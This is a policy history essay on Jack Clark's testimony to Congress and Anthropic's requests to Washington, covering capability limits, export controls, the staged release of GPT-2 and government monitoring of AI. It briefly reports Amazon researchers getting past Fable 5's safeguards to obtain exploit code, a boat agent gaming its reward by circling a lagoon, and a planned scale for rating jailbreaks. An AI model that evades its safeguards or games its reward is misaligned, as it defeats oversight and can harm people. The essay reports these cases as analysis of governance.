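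This relies much more heavily on the number. A rough indicator is good enough for a warning, but a limit has to cover the dangerous models and exclude the others, even when companies have a strong reason to get around it.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of his figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from a capability index called AECI:

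| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, even though their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could change their loss figures by adjusting how they train or test a model. The third is that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also warns that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Progress might then jump once the limit was lifted.

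There is one estimate of how much a limit would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). A cap on perplexity would therefore, at best, roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. The estimate may well be optimistic, because developers under a cap would put all their effort into methods the cap didn't restrict. Even so, halving the speed of AI progress would be a considerable achievement for any policy.

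Differences in how models split text into tokens also complicate comparisons between laboratories. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each assign a word a probability of 1/16, or 4 bits of surprisal. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16, while a model that splits it into two tokens averages 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 4, even though both predicted the word equally well.

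This objection is easier to answer than Kaplan's. Developers could compare the total bits each model needs for the same passage, however it divides the words. But at present each company tests its models on its own private code, so only the slopes of the curves can be compared. A shared test text would have to stay secret, or it would end up in the training data, and someone all the companies trusted would have to keep it. Clark suggested NIST for similar work in 2018.

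Kaplan would rather combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination seems to describe the danger better than any single number, and it would have caught o3. But it is harder to turn into a limit, because the measures can conflict and developers would have to decide in advance which ones could stop a training run.

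## Norms, export controls and law

Clark's April 2018 testimony covered three subjects, the first of which was norms and the last measurement. Norms are shared expectations about how developers should behave that are not law. The limits OpenAI proposed in November 2026 would be a norm until a government enforced them. In 2018 Clark thought such agreements should come before legislation, and that export controls did not suit AI at all. Anthropic, which he co-founded, now supports export controls on chips, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

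### Why Clark put norms first

Governments control missiles and nuclear equipment by watching a small number of suppliers and stopping shipments at borders. Clark did not think this would work for AI, because its capabilities were software that spread widely, ran on standard computers, and was being developed around the world.

He therefore wanted developers to think twice before releasing something that others could "trivially" repurpose for harm, and to examine their own work with an "adversary mindset". Once researchers, companies and officials had agreed on conventions, these could become "templates for law". Without such conventions, he expected the country to need "reactive regulation". He asked for more dialogue with officials and a workshop in Washington on malicious uses.

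Clark's main example was deepfakes, the face-swapping technique used to make fake pornography in 2017. He wrote that there was no indication that deepfakes had directly harmed anyone, which is hard to accept, since the people whose faces appeared had not consented. He was more worried about the use of the same technique in political propaganda.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report that Clark had helped to write two months earlier, made the argument more fully. It grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford and had 26 authors, among them Dario Amodei, then also at OpenAI. They expected AI to make skilled attacks require less work. In spear phishing, for example, a criminal researches one victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This takes too much work to do to everyone, but software could do it to thousands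 of people at once.

The report's most controversial suggestion was that AI researchers might sometimes publish less. The authors pictured openness as a scale. A vague description of a result helps only experts, while source code, a trained model and a tutorial let almost anyone reproduce it. They suggested three ways to stay lower on that scale:

- Researchers could assess the risks of a result before publishing it.
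- They could share dangerous work only with trusted organisations.
- Under "central access licensing", customers could use a model on the developer's computers without receiving a copy.

Brundage and colleagues also described a crackdown on deepfakes by Reddit and some pornography sites. It did not fully succeed, but they thought it had probably slowed the spread of the tool, at least among less sophisticated users.

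In May 2025, the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had already been removing such material, so the law partly followed an existing convention, as Clark had hoped. But it was also reactive regulation, since it came more than seven years after the first deepfakes.

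### The exchange with Darrell Issa

According to the transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, Issa argued for export controls on AI. He said that someone would inevitably turn AI into a weapon and that AI tools disproportionately favoured American companies. When the same had been true of satellites and nuclear technology, the United States had put strict export controls on anything with both civilian and military uses. He asked whether the Commerce Department needed specific authority to do this for AI.

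Clark called this "a question of existential importance", but said that export controls and arms controls did not really apply because AI ran on consumer hardware and used mathematics that 17-year-olds learn in every country, which left nothing specific to control. He proposed shared norms about acceptable use and safety, along with tracking what AI systems could do, but admitted that "we don't have the right tool today". He had already made the same case in writing.

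Issa asked whether companies that build powerful tools should also build in safeguards against secret misuse, and Clark agreed that they were responsible for developing safety in step with capabilities. Clark began to explain how to get everyone to use those safeguards, but Issa interrupted him. Issa said that the CIA director had just met Kim Jong Un because the North Korean leader couldn't be trusted with the tools he had, and that he therefore "might have a different view on the export controls".

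His example supports both sides. North Korea is a good reason to want controls on dangerous technology, but it also built nuclear weapons despite decades of such controls. A bigger problem is that Issa and Clark were talking about different things. Issa was worried about weapons, while Clark's answer was mostly about "fundamental AI development", and neither separated the underlying research from the chips or the finished systems.

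Congress gave the Commerce Department new authority over emerging technologies that August. In November 2018 the department asked for comments on controlling AI, including neural networks. The control on AI software it introduced in January 2020 covered only certain programs for training neural networks to analyse satellite images. This suggests that Clark was right about software, since the department had the authority Issa wanted and still found little to use it on.

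### Whether norms work

Clark told members he was confident that norms would work, because they had worked already. He cited research on bias, which he said had created "checks and balances" on AI "without the need for hard laws".

Bias is an unusually favourable case for norms because a company rarely gains much from a biased product, and public criticism gives it a reason to fix the problem. Developers who follow a norm against releasing a powerful model give up credit, customers or profit. Criminals don't care about their reputation among researchers, so everyone who might supply them has to follow the norm.

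Two of Clark's fellow witnesses raised related doubts while discussing privacy standards. Shapiro said that industry sometimes acts because it is concerned that government will, so a norm may depend on the threat of a law. Buchanan worried that people would agree on "best practices" that were nowhere near the best, and then think their work was done.

Brundage and colleagues offered a better precedent than bias. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They promoted a moratorium on some experiments, along with research on containment and a regulatory framework. This is close to the sequence Clark wanted. But the National Institutes of Health paid for much of the research and could make its guidelines a condition of funding. No government agency has that leverage over the leading AI companies, which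 raise their money from investors and customers.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tested a publication norm ten months after Clark's testimony. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network. OpenAI had trained it on text from about 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam, so it published a paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model and the training data. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

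Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the danger and obstructing reproducible science. Other critics thought GPT-2 was not dangerous enough to justify the fuss, or pointed out that the secrecy was good publicity for OpenAI. The Malicious Use report had already warned researchers not to use fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that was really about competition.

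Defenders replied that the field needed practice before it built something truly dangerous. OpenAI called the release an experiment and said it was not sure it had made the right decision.

Withholding GPT-2 could work only if others who were able to copy the model also chose not to release it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had reproduced GPT-2 and planned to release his version that summer. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, partly because he thought that ignoring the first attempt at a norm of withholding models would make later attempts harder. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released their own copy, which was enough to defeat the purpose of withholding the model. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and argued that others could easily do the same.

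When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That may be because GPT-2 was never very dangerous or because the delay helped, and there was no immediate full release to compare with. The delay did give outside researchers time to study how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it.

Central access has lasted better than staged publication. OpenAI offered its next major language model through an online service in 2020, and most leading American models now reach customers this way. Central access protects a company's business as well as the public, so companies have little reason to break the norm. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether companies would accept a norm that cost them money.

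### From software to chips

By June 2025 Clark was asking Congress for stronger export controls on advanced chips. This differed from his 2018 answer partly because that answer assumed AI ran on ordinary hardware. OpenAI's study of training compute, published four weeks after the 2018 hearing, showed that the leading systems needed far more than ordinary hardware.

The Malicious Use report had already made part of the argument for controlling hardware, noting that powerful computers were costly to obtain while software and research findings were easy to get. In an appendix, the report asked whether governments could monitor computing hardware much as they monitor nuclear material, and said this would be valuable if anyone later wanted enforceable limits on how the hardware was used. Clark did not mention the idea to Issa.

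The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips those in the middle tier could buy. Anthropic asked for tighter controls in its March 2025 submission to the White House on a national AI plan, and explained its position in more detail in its April comment on the rule.

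Anthropic supported the rule but wanted to lower the number of chips that buyers in the middle tier could buy without a licence, let countries with secure data centres obtain more through agreements with Washington, and give the Commerce Department more money for enforcement. Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in false baby bumps and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called these "tall tales". Both companies had an interest in the outcome, since controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals and deprive Nvidia of customers.

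The rule also restricted the weights, or learned parameters, of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It did not cover weights that developers had already made public.

The law firm Gibson Dunn predicted in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* that enough of the AI Diffusion Rule would survive the change of president for companies to start preparing. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect, and promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possibilities ranging from a stricter worldwide licensing system to controls aimed at places where smuggling was common.

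### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work, much as the Malicious Use report had suggested for hacking research. It made Claude Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, generally available.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an export control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export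 controls on a particular frontier model.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, the order denied attackers very little. But Anthropic had a stake in that conclusion, and according to the company, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

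The administration blamed Anthropic's behaviour for the export controls. A senior official said the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. The order therefore changed the product, but it probably did not make anyone much safer if other models could do the same work.

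Critics mostly attacked the procedure. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold, came after the release, and used export law for a purpose it was not designed for. Relations between the government and Anthropic were already so bad that it was hard to tell whether safety was the real motive. These are strong objections. A better-designed law would meet most of them, but it would still have to survive in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

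Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a process set out in statute. It later called for "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers. In 2018, by contrast, Clark had hoped that norms could often take the place of law.

His warning about reactive regulation, however, had come true for his own company. Nobody had agreed on how to judge the seriousness of a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic has since started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four things:

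- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily people can find it

Amazon's technique would score very low on the first, if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic hopes the scale will help form the basis for binding rules, which is almost exactly Clark's idea of norms as templates for law. The obvious risk is regulatory capture, since the companies would write the standard governments use to judge them.

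The government may be in no hurry to give up the export controls it already has. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said export controls could keep AI companies in line, according to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

### Algorithms, chips and finished models

Clark's 2018 argument holds for some parts of AI and fails for others:

| Target of control | Does the 2018 argument still hold? | Main reason |
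|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Mostly | Ideas spread through papers and people |
| Advanced chips | No | They are physical goods from a few suppliers |
| Models on the developer's computers | No | The developer can cut off access |
| Models with public weights | Yes, after publication | Anyone can keep and share a copy |

Clark's answer to Issa still mostly holds for algorithms. The design behind today's language models has been public since 2017, and US export rules generally exempt published research. Companies now keep more of their methods secret, so governments have more to protect than they did in 2018. But researchers take what they know to new jobs, and a rival who knows that a method exists can rediscover it more easily.

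Chips are the clearest exception, because a government can count them and only a few companies can make the best ones. Companies still get around chip controls through smuggling and by renting computing power from data centres abroad. The controls also work slowly. After more than two years of them, Anthropic still judged DeepSeek's R1 to be only about six months behind in security-related abilities. Critics can fairly say the controls achieved little, though supporters can reply that the gap might otherwise have closed. No one can observe what Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips.

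The 2018 argument needs the most qualification when applied to finished models. The June order took effect within hours because customers used Fable 5 on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Clark had written about software that anyone could copy, but outsiders could not copy Fable 5. Still, switching off one model does not remove its capabilities from the world. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) points out that the June order was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere.

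A developer can't shut off a model after publishing its weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are a plausible one, because running a large model for thousands of simultaneous attacks takes a lot of computing power even when the weights are free. Controls on chips are much less useful against a single attacker who needs to use the model only a few times.

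The other time to act is before a model is published, but the US government has no direct authority over a company in Beijing that wants to publish its own. It can make chips harder to buy or try to agree with China on what developers should not release. The second option is close to what Clark recommended to Issa in 2018, when he said countries needed shared norms about what was acceptable.

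## From a public forecasting service to a monitoring plan, 2019 to 2022

In 2018, Clark told Issa that governments should track what AI systems could do, but admitted that they did not yet have the right tool. He spent much of the next four years working out what that tool might be. In 2019 he compared it to a weather service. In 2021 he and a Cambridge researcher published a plan for it, and in 2022 he asked the Senate to fund parts of it.

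### AI that is "good enough"

In his written testimony to the Science Committee on 26 June 2019, Clark argued that many AI systems had recently gone from "barely usable" to "good enough" for companies to deploy. That did not make them good, and he wanted members to ask "for whom" they were good enough. Accuracy on one major speech-recognition benchmark had risen from 84% in 2011 to 95% in 2017, but he told the committee that such systems did extremely badly with heavily accented English. Image-recognition software that could name products from rich countries failed on products from poor ones.

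Clark sorted the ways AI goes wrong into two groups. In a failure of process, the people building a system do their work badly. For example, Google's photo software labelled a Black man as a gorilla, probably because Google had collected too little data and had not tested for the problem before release. In a failure of the learning algorithm, the weakness is in how the system learns. Researchers found that pasting an elephant into an ordinary photograph made image-recognition software misidentify other things in the picture. The boat that circled a lagoon for points is another example of this kind of failure.

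Some failures involve both a badly chosen objective and a lack of research into the system's effects on people. For example, a video site may train its software to keep people watching without studying how the videos affect them, and the software may learn that extreme videos keep them watching.

Failures of process and failures of the algorithm overlap somewhat, because choosing a bad objective is also a human mistake, but the distinction helps in deciding what to test. Clark thought failures of process were more common and did more harm in 2019, while failures of the algorithm might matter more in the long run. A government that tested only for failures of process would be well prepared for the problems of 2019 but less prepared for later ones.

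### The requests of June 2019

Clark wanted "the equivalent of a publicly funded weather forecasting service" for AI, so that people could see problems and solutions that were still over the horizon. He thought a modest investment would be enough to begin, and made three specific requests:

- The government, perhaps through NIST, should build a "bias test suite", a collection of datasets for checking whether a system works equally well for different people. It should then keep testing systems that are on sale or in use.
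- Federal agencies should be more open about which AI systems they buy and how they use them.
- Congress should give NIST more money for measuring AI, as a bill called the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act proposed. It should also spend more on university research, without taking the money from other science.

The request about federal purchases was the easiest to carry out, because the government could publish a list of its own purchases without any new power over companies. The list would not cover private use. Clark had gathered data on AI use for the AI Index for more than two years and found the results "piecemeal and partial". Often the only evidence that an organisation used a system was the seller's press release, a news report or a leak.

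Don Beyer of Virginia asked what happens when AI runs everything else, which he called "the Skynet question" after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Clark replied that the country should build institutions now that could cope with very powerful systems later. An agency that learned to test the AI of 2019 would already exist when more dangerous systems arrived. This connects testing narrow AI to preparing for AGI better than Brockman had a year earlier. It depends only on the staff and their habits carrying over, and doesn't require anyone to predict the date of AGI from today's scores.

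### Whittaker, Buolamwini and the case for rules first

Clark's fellow witnesses also wanted outsiders to test AI, and in his spoken remarks he borrowed their idea of "algorithmic impact assessments". Whittaker's AI Now Institute had published a scheme for these in 2018. Before committing to a system, an agency would review its likely effects and consult the public, including the people the system would be used to judge. According to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Clark suggested that government, universities and industry develop such tools together. Whittaker wanted Congress to require companies as well as agencies to carry out the assessments.

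Whittaker and Clark both complained that nobody could properly measure what AI was doing. Clark mainly blamed a lack of public investment and expertise, while Whittaker (2019), in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, blamed corporate secrecy. She asked Congress to make companies waive trade-secret claims that block oversight, tell consumers which AI systems make decisions about them, and protect whistleblowers. When McNerney worried about losing ground to China, Whittaker explained that she wanted companies to stop using secrecy against auditors and researchers, not to publish everything.

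Roger Marshall of Kansas asked how to make developers build in safety features that customers might not notice. Clark suggested competitions, such as one to build the least biased system. Whittaker said companies should be liable for the harm their systems cause.

Her written examples show why she did not want to wait for better measurement. In Arkansas, a faulty system gave chronically ill Medicaid patients far too little home care, and some were left in their own waste or unable to get food. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and eventually audited the system. The patients needed a way to challenge the decision, and better forecasts of AI progress would not have given them one. At the border, the immigration service changed its risk-assessment software in 2017 so that it could recommend detention but never release, a problem people could see without a benchmark.

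On the other hand, a rule against biased software does little until someone decides how to measure bias and how much is too much. Whittaker had the stronger case about systems that were already deciding who got care or went free. Clark's approach makes more sense for abilities that don't exist yet, because legislators can't easily write rules for something nobody has seen. When McNerney asked whether Clark's recommendations would bring a broader set of values into AI, Clark called them "necessary but not sufficient".

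Buolamwini's evidence raised a difficulty for Clark's test suite. In 2014 Facebook researchers reported 97.35% accuracy on the leading face-recognition benchmark, but about 77% of the faces in it were male and more than 80% were white. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) listed the make-up of seven well-known collections of faces, including one from NIST, the agency Clark wanted to run the tests. In NIST's collection, 82% of the faces had lighter skin, so the agency would have had to improve its own data first.

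But her experience also supports him. She and a colleague, Deborah Raji, had found that an Amazon product misjudged the gender of 31% of women of colour and of no white men. Two Amazon executives publicly attacked the research, and more than 70 researchers signed a letter defending it. Amazon would probably have found it harder to dismiss the same finding from a federal agency than from a graduate student and an undergraduate.

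Buolamwini was also the only witness to propose a new source of money. She said a 0.5% tax on the revenue of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple would raise more than $4 billion for research in the public interest. That would have been far more than the "modest investment" Clark had in mind.

### Deepfakes before the Intelligence Committee

Clark had already testified to the House Intelligence Committee on 13 June 2019, at a hearing about deepfakes and other manipulated media. A few weeks earlier, a video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, slowed down to make her sound drunk, had spread online. The edit required no AI, so a service that tracked only AI would have given no warning of it.

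Deepfakes themselves support Clark's case better. When Anthony Gonzalez of Ohio raised them at the Science Committee's hearing, Clark replied that Congress could have discussed them two years earlier if anyone had been reading the research. He wanted government to look for the next such problem in the current literature. This version of his proposal needs the fewest resources, since it requires only a few knowledgeable people and no secret data.

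### The plan of August 2021

Clark was at Anthropic when he wrote the plan with Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), they argued that governments already relied on figures for inflation and road traffic, but that for AI they mostly consulted experts as issues arose, which was too slow.

They distinguished between two words that Clark had used loosely in 2018. Measurement is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring is repeating the measurement over time so that officials notice changes. A government that monitored several areas could also compare them. For example, if tools for attacking computers were improving much faster than tools for defending them, the government could put more money into defence.

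Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor both AI already in use and new capabilities. Monitoring AI in use would include checking whether it was biased, whether it worked in unfamiliar conditions, and whether people could use it to cause harm. To track new capabilities, officials could count research papers, follow benchmark scores, and estimate how much data, money and compute researchers were using. They could also compare scores on a standard image test with scores on harder versions that contain cartoons, sculptures or confusing photographs. If only the standard score rises, the software is getting better at the test without becoming much more dependable.

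Staff would first ask departments what they needed to know. They would then look for an existing test, pay for a new one if none existed, and run it repeatedly. Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments should set the goals and keep the core datasets and search tools, while universities and contractors could do some of the technical work. They preferred in-house staff, who would be closer to the officials using the results and could advise other departments too. The plan could be as small as extra money for teams that already did similar work, or as large as a new department. As in 2018, Clark gave no budget or number of staff.

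They suggested eight pilot projects, which would depend on quite different sources of information:

| What officials want to know | Pilot project | Likely source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Where harmful bias comes from | Find out whom AI datasets leave out, and pay to fill the gaps | Mostly public datasets |
| How competitive the country is | Analyse research papers by country | Public |
| How fast an important field is moving | Hold competitions, such as finding flaws in vision software | Volunteers |
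| How to speed up useful products | Pay for better tests in commercially important areas | Public research |
| How jobs may change | Track the use of AI for particular tasks | Employers and sellers |
| What harm AI is doing | Keep a national record of incidents | Victims, journalists and companies |
| Which sectors use AI | Count the systems in use | Employers and sellers |
| Whom to regulate | Track who controls talent, data and computing power | Mostly companies |

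The projects that use public data would have been fairly easy to start in 2021. Officials would learn more about the effects of AI from the harder projects, but those depend on answers from organisations that may not want to give them.

The most obvious danger in Whittlestone and Clark's plan was that a government would set up a measurement body with no connection to the people making decisions, so they wanted to start with small projects that a particular department had asked for. They acknowledged that the work could threaten privacy, and that scores alone can't capture a system's effect on society. They also warned that if governments let industry define a good test, companies would "mark their own work". The warning also applied to Clark, who was by then a founder of an AI company.

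They predicted that without such a plan, companies would exploit the lack of monitoring, surprised governments would pass hurried laws, and industry would fund measurement that served its own interests. These predictions are plausible but hard to check, because they have no dates and governments have since adopted parts of the plan.

### One example from start to finish

Whittlestone and Clark's most developed example was bias in face recognition. They started with Gender Shades, a 2018 project in which Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran a one-time test of commercial software. IBM responded by updating its product. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems, found large differences between demographic groups, and published some 1,200 pages of extra analysis. Whittlestone and Clark wanted the next step to be testing that produced results continuously.

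Suppose a police ministry asks whether it should buy a facial recognition product. The measurement team must first decide what to test. Gender Shades tested whether software could guess a person's gender, but the police want to know whether the product can tell if two photographs show the same person. A product could do well at one task and badly at the other.

Next the team needs photographs. If it picks 1,000 people without much thought, perhaps only 40 will be darker-skinned women. Say the product makes mistakes on 12 of those women and on 8 of the other 960 people. With 20 mistakes in all, the seller can truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, even though the error rate is 30% for darker-skinned women and less than 1% for everyone else.

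Forty people are also too few for a reliable estimate. The true error rate for darker-skinned women could easily be anywhere from 16% to 44%. If the team tested 250 of them and got the same 30% result, the range would narrow to about 24% to 36%. The team should choose enough people from each group and publish a separate figure for each, as Buolamwini had urged.

The ministry rejects the product, and the company retrains it. AI products change often, so monitoring is more useful here than a single audit. The team runs the same test on every new version and may find that the error rate for darker-skinned women has fallen to 5% but the rate for elderly people has doubled. It publishes the results, which other buyers can use to compare products. Whittlestone and Clark hoped such rankings would make companies compete to be fair, much as the Energy Star label encourages them to save electricity.

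Even with the test, someone still has to decide what error rate is acceptable and whether the police should use face recognition at all. Whittaker told the 2019 hearing that even perfectly accurate AI could do harm if those in power used it to track vulnerable people.

### How far AI resembles the weather

A public weather service takes the same measurements every day and lets anyone build on them, including private forecasters. This part of Clark's comparison holds up well. Gender Shades, for instance, built on a dataset and method that NIST had developed earlier. The comparison also explains why the funding should be public. From 2015 to 2017 Amazon held a yearly contest for robots that pick items off shelves and put them away. Whittlestone and Clark understood that Amazon ended it because progress had been slower than the company hoped. Unlike a weather service, which keeps measuring rainfall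 in dry years, a company has little reason to keep paying for disappointing results.

The comparison is much weaker for data collection, because anyone with a thermometer can measure the air temperature, whereas companies keep a lot of information from the public. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark ruled out trying to get that information. Governments would look at what was on sale and would not seek more information than an ordinary customer could get, with some allowance for companies sharing confidential information about security threats. This limit was convenient for Anthropic, although it also made the plan easier for other companies and cautious governments to accept.

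Customer access is enough for the face-recognition example, since a ministry can buy the product and test it. Early warning requires more, because a customer can't test a model before its release, and the danger may already have arrived by then. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, warns that someone could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. It calls for compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. It also calls for whistleblower protection, which Whittaker had requested in 2019.

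Unlike a weather forecast, an AI forecast can also change what it predicts, because people who build AI read what others publish about it. At the 2019 hearing, Paul Tonko of New York described researchers in Albany who were detecting deepfakes by how often the people in them blinked. Once that method is public, a forger knows to make the faces blink normally. Sometimes the government wants a reaction, as when a company improves its product to climb a fairness ranking, but a company can also raise its score without improving the product. And if officials act on a warning and prevent the harm, the forecast will look wrong.

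Weather forecasters also get much faster feedback. They are doing well if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they gave a 70% chance, and a year of daily forecasts is enough to check. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to ask which uses of AI might be possible in two to five years. A service that made its first forecasts in August 2021 could not have checked the earliest of them until 2023 or the latest until 2026. By then the technology had changed so much that the service's old record might have been a poor guide to its accuracy on new forecasts.

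Inflation, which Whittlestone and Clark mentioned only in passing, is a closer match. Statisticians must keep updating the list of goods they track, people change their behaviour in response to the figures, and governments can legally require companies to answer many official surveys. A statistical office for AI is a less exciting idea than a forecasting service, but it is closer to what a government could have built in 2021. The comparison also usefully lowers expectations, because economists are much better at measuring last month's prices than at predicting economic crises.

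### The Senate testimony of September 2022

Clark's next major appearance was on 29 September 2022, at the Senate Commerce Committee hearing *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies*. Congress had just passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which supported chip manufacturing and research and assigned NIST work on AI testing. Clark, now speaking for Anthropic, asked the senators to fund it fully.

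Clark said that AI had entered a period of "industrialization". A single model could now do many tasks, but training one cost millions to tens of millions of dollars. Universities had run most of the largest AI experiments from the 1960s until 2010, but companies now ran nearly all of them. In his written testimony, Clark therefore supported the proposed National AI Research Resource, which would give academic researchers access to large computers. The proposal was partly about measurement, because outsiders often find things that developers miss. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, users discovered that it could do some basic programming. Researchers could also check whether a diagnostic system that worked elsewhere still worked with a nearby hospital's equipment and patients.

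Clark suggested that NIST use "fact-finding teams" to find the areas where industry and universities most needed better tests, and then create those tests. He said Anthropic tried to use every outside test it could find and "can't get enough of them". Companies like his would thus have been among the main beneficiaries of public spending on tests, though shared tests are also useful to buyers and critics. Without that spending, Anthropic would have had to create more tests itself.

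Clark also wanted the government to measure AI abroad, and he compared the United States with China to show why. In 2021 American research received about 30% of citations at AI conferences and Chinese research just over 15%, but China published over 60% more papers and filed 51% of the world's AI patents. Chinese teams had written 58% of the leading papers on re-identification, which means recognising the same person on different security cameras. He concluded that the two countries were at roughly the same point.

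The publication figures are weak evidence of a country's ability to build advanced AI, since they mostly show how active researchers are. The 11-month delay in his GPT-3 example is more informative than publication or patent counts. OpenAI described the model in May 2020, and the Chinese company Huawei published the first public replication in April 2021.

Some of the ideas in Clark's April 2018 testimony had gone by 2022, but measurement now ran through nearly everything he asked for:

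| Part of the proposal | April 2018 | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | A logical choice to lead the work | Builder of tests, with teams to find out what is needed |
| Missing data | Cars, robots, health care and where organisations use AI | Progress at home, among allies and in rival countries |
| Purpose | Mainly to inform policymakers | Also to give buyers confidence and help products succeed |
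| Prizes | The most concrete request | No request |
| Office of Technology Assessment | A possible revival | No mention |
| Computing power for universities | Not part of the measurement plan | A national research resource, paired with places to test AI |

Clark no longer mentioned the weather service either. He now compared AI testing with the safety standards that give people confidence in cars, food and drugs. Those systems differ widely in the United States, where regulators must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, a carmaker certifies for itself that its cars meet federal standards, and most food goes on sale without any approval. Clark did not say which system he had in mind for AI, and he did not ask the Senate to make any test compulsory.

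## What Anthropic has asked of Washington since 2023

Clark led Anthropic's policy team for most of the period after his 2022 Senate testimony, and the company's requests to Washington grew out of his own earlier ones. In 2018 he had wanted the government to learn about AI. Anthropic later asked that the government test individual models, and that developers disclose information or meet conditions. In June 2023 it wanted mandatory outside testing before release, but in 2025 it mostly asked for disclosure. Then in June 2026 it wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models.

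### A budget for NIST, then conditions for developers

Clark never put a figure on his 2018 plan, but Anthropic did in April 2023. In *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST*, the company asked Congress to raise NIST's AI funding by $15 million over that year's level and add 22 posts, which would double its AI staff. NIST had already requested a third of the money and about half of the posts, so Anthropic was adding $10 million and 11 posts. This was a small sum even then. Seven months earlier, Clark had told the Senate that training a single model could cost tens of millions of dollars.

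NIST would use the money to catalogue existing tests, check whether they were scientifically sound and design better ones, all of which the 2018 testimony had proposed. Anthropic also wanted NIST to run a voluntary testing service for language models, like the one it already ran for face recognition, so that developers could find dangers before releasing a model. This went further than the 2018 proposal, which was to study the field rather than test particular products.

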